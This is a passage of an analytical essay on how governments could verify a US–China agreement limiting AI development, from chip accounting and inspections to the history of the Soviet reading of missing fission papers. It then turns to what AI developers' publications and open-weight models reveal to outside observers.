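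An agreement would therefore have to slow algorithmic progress too. Plan A holds it back while letting the legal stock of chips grow, because new methods can spread to a secret project but chips can't. If governments managed to halve the rate of progress, the time in each column would double, as the 1.7-fold row shows.

The same critic doubts that they could do even that much. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI "smoother" to use. Outside academics suspect that the model has also become more capable, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter, other companies have copied the method. He would prefer to dismantle the factories and their equipment, since these are physical objects that governments can count. He thinks rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again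 would take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but repeated its concern that a small hidden stock would then matter more.

The threefold and sixfold rates may also overstate the problem, because they come from years when companies could test ideas on ever larger clusters. Another reader estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a secret project with a fixed stock of chips would improve its own methods much more slowly and would depend heavily on what it could learn from others.

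### Watching the researchers

Much research appears to need few chips, which is a serious problem for this kind of agreement. MIRI cites a study of recent innovations in which about two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A similar share used fewer than 10²² calculations in their experiments, MIRI's proposed threshold for monitoring a training run. Sixteen H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed would reach that threshold in about 18 days. MIRI estimates that chip controls would stop only about a third of algorithmic innovation.

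MIRI responds that an idea still has to work on a large scale. Above the threshold, developers would have to show inspectors their code, and software would compare it with a list of approved methods. An unapproved method would be evidence of forbidden research. These checks would keep cheaters from testing their ideas on monitored chips, but a project with 500,000 chips of its own could test them on those instead.

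Inspectors could also watch AI researchers. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. One of its researchers guesses, in what he calls "uncertain gut estimates", that if the 500 most important stopped working, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. If he is right, inspectors could focus on about 500 people, which is manageable, and if several of them disappeared from public life at once, that would be a strong clue. American inspectors would find it harder to monitor researchers in China, because the government under suspicion would decide whom they could meet.

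Watching people will reveal less as AI systems take over research. The MIRI researcher gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement early. Under Plan A, the two governments would monitor how people use the legal AI systems, so a secret project could not easily use them for its own research. It would have to run AI researchers on its hidden chips, which would leave fewer chips for training. But it might be able to start from an open-weight model downloaded before the deal, and one reader warned that newly published methods could make such models dangerous.

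War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues that every extra check may expose valuable secrets, while measures that protect those secrets leave more doubt about compliance. Inspectors who read training code to look for forbidden methods will also learn a company's permitted ones. Iran has long complained that inspections help its enemies, and either side could make the same complaint about AI inspections, honestly or as an excuse.

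### After a discovery

Detection deters cheating only if it has consequences. MIRI proposes that governments start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage or destroy the forbidden project. One of its researchers describes the result as "verification at gunpoint", in which a country that cannot prove its innocence risks losing its data centres. He thinks leaders would go this far if they believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

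Plan A relies on a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country keeps its newest data centres where the other can reach them, so either can destroy the other's if the deal breaks down. This should discourage a government from openly abandoning the agreement.

The threat works less well against a hidden project. If the two countries destroyed 99 percent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, about 2 million would remain. A surviving secret project with 500,000 would then have a quarter of the world's compute. Retaliation against legal data centres could therefore make cheating more valuable, unless the other side also found the hidden site.

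Governments would probably also have to decide on incomplete evidence. The diversion estimate assumes that China avoids leaving clear proof, so American leaders might know only that thousands of chips were missing. The American government went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons programmes that did not exist, and an attack on a Chinese building that turned out to be a cold store would be far more dangerous. Demanding an inspection is a better first step, but the agreement would have to specify what happens if China refuses.

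*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that Plan A goes into great detail about making compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot give a government a reason to keep its promises as leaders and the balance of power change. He also points out that the two sides would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. These criticisms seem right. They suggest that Plan A covers how to find a violation in more detail than how to respond to one, though they don't show that detection would fail.

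Optimists reply that two governments willing to sign such a deal would both be afraid of AI, and so would not want to cheat. The critic who would dismantle the factories puts the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at more than 70 percent, and expects its owner's rivals to bomb it. Another reader answered that fear only changes where the two governments set the limit, and that each would still gain an advantage by secretly going slightly beyond it. A government may keep its word for other reasons, including its reputation, but there would be little need for inspectors if nobody wanted to cheat.

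MIRI also discusses a way to judge how urgent a suspected violation is. An international team could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a violator might have, and see how far it got. The MIRI researcher is undecided about the idea, because the team would be doing the research that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments were still talking in late 2026, but neither had accepted a binding limit on AI development, declared its chips to the other or opened its data centres to foreign inspectors.

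Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet either, including, as Friedman notes, many of the systems that Plan A needs by its own assessment. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building it and may be biased towards optimism. The American bill on chip location checks would cover only exports, and Chinese regulators already suspect that such features are a means of control.

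Governments could start compiling records of chip sales without waiting for a treaty. Plan A's estimate assumes that China prepares for only a year before the deal, but negotiations could easily last longer, and a government that expected to sign could set chips aside that whole time. Inspectors will depend on records of who bought which chips in the years before anyone had to declare them.

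## Open research as a source of warning: the missing fission papers and AI today

Scientists normally publish their work, so outsiders can learn something when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals, and correctly concluded that other countries were secretly building an atomic bomb. But Soviet spies had already given his government much better evidence, and physicists had begun withholding papers before the United States had a serious bomb project to hide.

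### How the fission papers disappeared

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons, particles from the nucleus of an atom, can split uranium. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, it could start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, tried to stop colleagues from publishing on the subject.

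In early 1939, Szilard proposed that authors still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

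Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. It doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees, and it believed, because of an inaccurate American news release, that the main result was already public. In April 1939 the team published a paper estimating that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

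Szilard had failed to stop the publication of fission research, but the war led British, French and German scientists to stop publishing it after September 1939. Americans continued until June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley described the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists from as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, slightly earlier than Weart does. The journals published the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

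Secrecy probably slowed other countries down. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

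### What Flyorov knew and what the spies knew

Flyorov had a personal reason to follow the journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. This was a major result, but American physicists published nothing in response. According to a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, a colleague of the two Soviet physicists later said that this silence helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working on a bomb.

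Flyorov joined the air force after Germany invaded in June 1941, but kept reading about uranium when he could. The biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he noticed that papers that had appeared regularly before the war had disappeared. He wrote to several scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb, it would be too late to argue about who was to blame for the Soviet Union's failure to build one. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* adds that he had also sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb.

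By then Moscow had held a far more detailed warning for six months. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists, had reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that building it might take two or three years. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that John Cairncross, a Briton spying for the Soviet Union, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October.

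| Question | Missing papers | MAUD report |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone working on a bomb? | Probably | Yes, in Britain |
| Is a bomb possible? | Other physicists may think so | Yes, according to six physicists who had studied the question |
| How much uranium would it need? | No information | About 25 pounds, highly enriched |
| How long would it take? | No information | Two or three years |

The Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the British and Americans of trying to lure the Soviet Union into wasting money on a scientific dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Further reports gradually reduced his doubts. A review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Beria told Stalin about the British and American plans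 in early 1942. That was probably before Flyorov's letter.

Flyorov's inference could still have been useful, because it did not depend on the spies whom Beria distrusted. British intelligence could have fed Cairncross a false report, but getting dozens of physicists in several countries to stop publishing would have been much harder. Holloway does not describe anyone in Moscow comparing the silence with the spies' reports.

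Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, remembered Flyorov's letters as an essential reason for starting the programme. But it is unclear whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him, and a Russian historian has complained that distorted versions of the letters are circulating. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995 doubted that the letter alone would have been enough. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports.

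On 28 September 1942, after new information had arrived about German research, Stalin ordered work on uranium to resume. The spies' reports were probably the main cause. They provided more information than the lack of published fission papers did, and they continued to arrive.

### What silence can show

Flyorov's conclusion was correct in April 1942, but the same reasoning would have misled him in the summer of 1940. American fission papers had stopped appearing by then, yet the US government's uranium committee was almost inactive and had told physicists to organise any censorship themselves. President Roosevelt did not approve a serious effort to explore a bomb until October 1941. For more than a year, the missing papers were evidence of worried scientists, not of a large government project.

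During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy. TIME's readers could learn that American physicists were hiding military work, but not what the work was.

Silence is informative only if outsiders know how much a group would normally publish. If a group publishes r papers a year at random times, the chance that it publishes none in t years is

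e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.72.

| Usual papers per year | Chance of a silent six months | Chance of a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |

If papers came out at random times, about 18 of every 1,000 groups that average four papers a year would publish nothing in a given year. Real papers tend to come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than that. Even at this lower rate, if one more group had stopped publishing to work on a covert project, an analyst who investigated all 19 would find 18 false alarms.

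A whole field going quiet is much harder to explain by chance. Ten such groups would normally publish 40 papers a year between them, and the chance that all ten would publish nothing for six months is about one in 500 million. But something other than secrecy may have affected all the groups at once.

Missing papers can wrongly suggest a secret project. Soviet nuclear research largely stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. Kurchatov, for example, was protecting ships from magnetic mines. An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have suspected a bomb project that did not exist.

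Scientists also stop publishing because their funding ends or their employer wants to protect a commercial advantage. An analyst can test some of these explanations. If publishing falls across all of physics, war work is a likely cause. If only one promising topic disappears while its authors keep their jobs and publish nothing else, secrecy becomes more likely. A list of missing authors is usually more useful than a count of missing papers because an analyst can use it to find out where the people have gone.

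### The argument over giving up dangerous research

Openness can also help a covert project directly. Holloway describes how the physicist Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, published a method for calculating how much uranium would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, built on the paper and calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. Iraq's scientists later similarly used declassified American papers on enrichment.

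The US government published Smyth's account five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist of problems, and filled some of its gaps with stolen documents. American officials had several reasons to release it, including the public's right to know and the hope that one approved account would prevent uncontrolled leaks. They also expected the Soviet government to learn most of it anyway.

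Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew a much stricter conclusion in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a policy he called relinquishment. He feared that advances in these fields would let small groups do enormous harm, because the technologies depend more on knowledge than on rare materials or large factories. Inspectors would verify relinquishment on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report violations.

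Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible, and pointed to experience with the Biological Weapons Convention. That example is weaker than he suggested, because the convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union had violated it for two decades. His argument was stronger when he wrote that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from permitted work.

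The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and still would not work. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that it would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, while those who might develop defences would fall behind. He cited computer viruses as a comparison, since defenders can counter them because they study them openly. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that if the democracies suppressed such research at home, other countries would develop the technology first.

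The record of secret projects partly supports Kurzweil and Drexler. Anti-doping laboratories could not detect the steroid THG until someone sent them a sample, so defenders sometimes need to know exactly what they are looking for. But Kurzweil and Drexler underrate how much a ban can help detection, since the duty to report nuclear sites makes an undeclared one so suspicious.

Kurzweil also thought some information was too dangerous to publish. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote in The New York Times that the US government had been wrong to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They disagreed mainly about how much research to stop.

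*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that the effects of openness depend on whether a developer shares its source code, scientific methods, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. Bostrom thought openness about safety and goals was probably good. Sharing code and methods would spread benefits in the short term, but could later help rivals catch up and leave the leading developer less time to make its system safe.

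His main concern was a race between developers, but the distinction is useful for detection too. A company that discloses what its AI can do tells outsiders what to watch for without explaining how to build it. Disclosure still gives a covert project some help by showing what is possible, as Hiroshima showed Soviet scientists that a bomb would work.

### A weaker baseline for AI

AI developers used to publish much more of their work. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important.

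The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new companies and stricter questions in the 2025 edition, so the three averages are not directly comparable. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

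Developers disclosed especially little about their training data and training compute. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from its buildings and chip purchases, but they need the company's own figures to learn how much went into a particular model.

Commercial secrecy makes a covert project harder to notice. If a government quietly took over the most advanced work at a company that had already stopped publishing its methods, the company's publication record would hardly change, and Flyorov's approach would fail. Fission papers had appeared regularly until the war, so their disappearance in 1940 was conspicuous.

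Outsiders can still watch for changes in other public activity. Leading developers release products and publish safety reports, and their researchers speak at conferences. If a company with thousands of chips stopped releasing models but kept hiring, outsiders would have reason to ask why. The explanation might be ordinary, such as a failed training run or a decision to sell to fewer customers.

### What DeepSeek's papers revealed

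Chinese developers have often published more than their American rivals. In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model with a detailed technical report. The company had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with all the chips running continuously. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released five months earlier and had broadly comparable test results.

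DeepSeek also explained how it had saved so much compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Its engineers sped up many of the calculations by using less precise numbers, and arranged the work so that slow connections caused less delay.

A cluster of this size would draw only about 2 megawatts, so a satellite search might well miss it. DeepSeek had therefore published a way to train a strong model at a site that is hard to find, and anyone running a covert project could read it.

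Watchers also learned from DeepSeek's report that a limit on very large data centres would not prevent training runs of this kind, and roughly how many chips to look for. Without it, they might have kept basing their estimates on Meta's figures. A government setting a compute threshold for an agreement would have good reason to be glad that DeepSeek published the report.

The figures can also mislead because they cover only V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated that they exclude earlier research and experiments. A project starting from nothing would need more chips or more time and would leave a larger trace, although published results would spare it some of the failed experiments.

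In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model, which it had trained to work through problems step by step, and outside researchers reproduced parts of the method on small models within weeks. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek reported that this additional training had cost only $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. It also disclosed in the accompanying material that it had used Nvidia A100 chips in earlier experiments. A Chinese company could have bought A100s legally before the export controls of October 2022, so owning some was weak evidence of smuggling.

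How much published methods help depends on what drives progress. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas matter less if developers advance mainly by building larger systems with known techniques, and the same applies to published ideas. A covert project that needs a hundred thousand chips gains little from a paper unless its methods reduce that number. V3's methods did reduce the number of chips needed, so the report is more useful to a covert project than a paper that only improved performance on the same hardware.

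### The lag behind the leading models

An open-weight model reveals even more than a paper does. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Its late 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year.

A short lag between the leading AI systems and open-weight models helps outsiders. Independent researchers can test an open-weight model without asking the developer's permission, and so learn in detail what the leading systems could do a few months earlier. But a covert project can start from the same model. It would then need to hide only the additional training, which can require far fewer chips than building a model from the beginning.

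The four-month figure compares models that companies have released, and their best internal systems may be further ahead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, about seven months later. In July 2025 the company said that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

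If a company keeps a model private for six months and open-weight developers match it four months after its release, outsiders can first examine that level of ability ten months after the company reached it. The delay varies a lot between models, so ten months is only an illustration. If the model helps with AI research, the company could use it to speed up the development of its successor before anyone outside knows the model exists.

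Companies need time to test a model and make it safe for customers, so a delay in releasing it is very weak evidence of a covert project. Outsiders can still try to detect development sooner. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, so officials may get a warning that the public does not.

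Employees are the first to know about internal models but, as with He Jiankui's colleagues, what they know helps outsiders only if they tell someone. OpenAI's mathematics result became public because the company chose to announce it, and the company might have kept a more worrying ability secret.

### Reading a government's papers and recruitment

Intelligence analysts have long followed scientists as well as their papers. At the end of the Second World War, Soviet officials took German specialists east to work on uranium and related problems. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article by Lowenhaupt from the CIA's archives, describes how American analysts used traces of these specialists and other scraps of information to study the early Soviet programme. Holloway puts the number of Germans taken at about 200, not all of whom worked directly on the bomb project.

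Private researchers now do similar work with public records. In *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), the company Strider Technologies used publications, biographies and recruitment notices to trace scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. It reported that at least 162 of them had returned to China between 1987 and 2021, and that some went on to work on military technologies such as hypersonic missiles. But Los Alamos also does much unclassified science, and researchers often move home for university jobs, so the total is weak evidence of how many joined secret projects.

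Purchase records can provide more specific evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. The contracts showed what the military was buying, including systems for analysing intelligence and controlling drones. The report estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It used only public notices, so it probably missed the most sensitive projects.

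These methods are better at measuring a known programme than at finding a hidden one. A contract notice shows that a government office was willing to disclose the purchase. Analysts can still look for a gap, such as a military institute that recruits many AI specialists but publishes no papers and announces no contracts. They would need to compare it with similar institutes before treating the gap as suspicious.

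Publishing findings based on open sources can also lead a government to restrict access to those sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that studies by American research centres, including the Georgetown one, had prompted Chinese authorities to limit foreign access to some databases. That spring, CNKI, China's largest academic database, also cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection. An analyst abroad who now finds fewer Chinese papers on a sensitive subject has to check whether researchers stopped publishing or foreigners lost access to their work.
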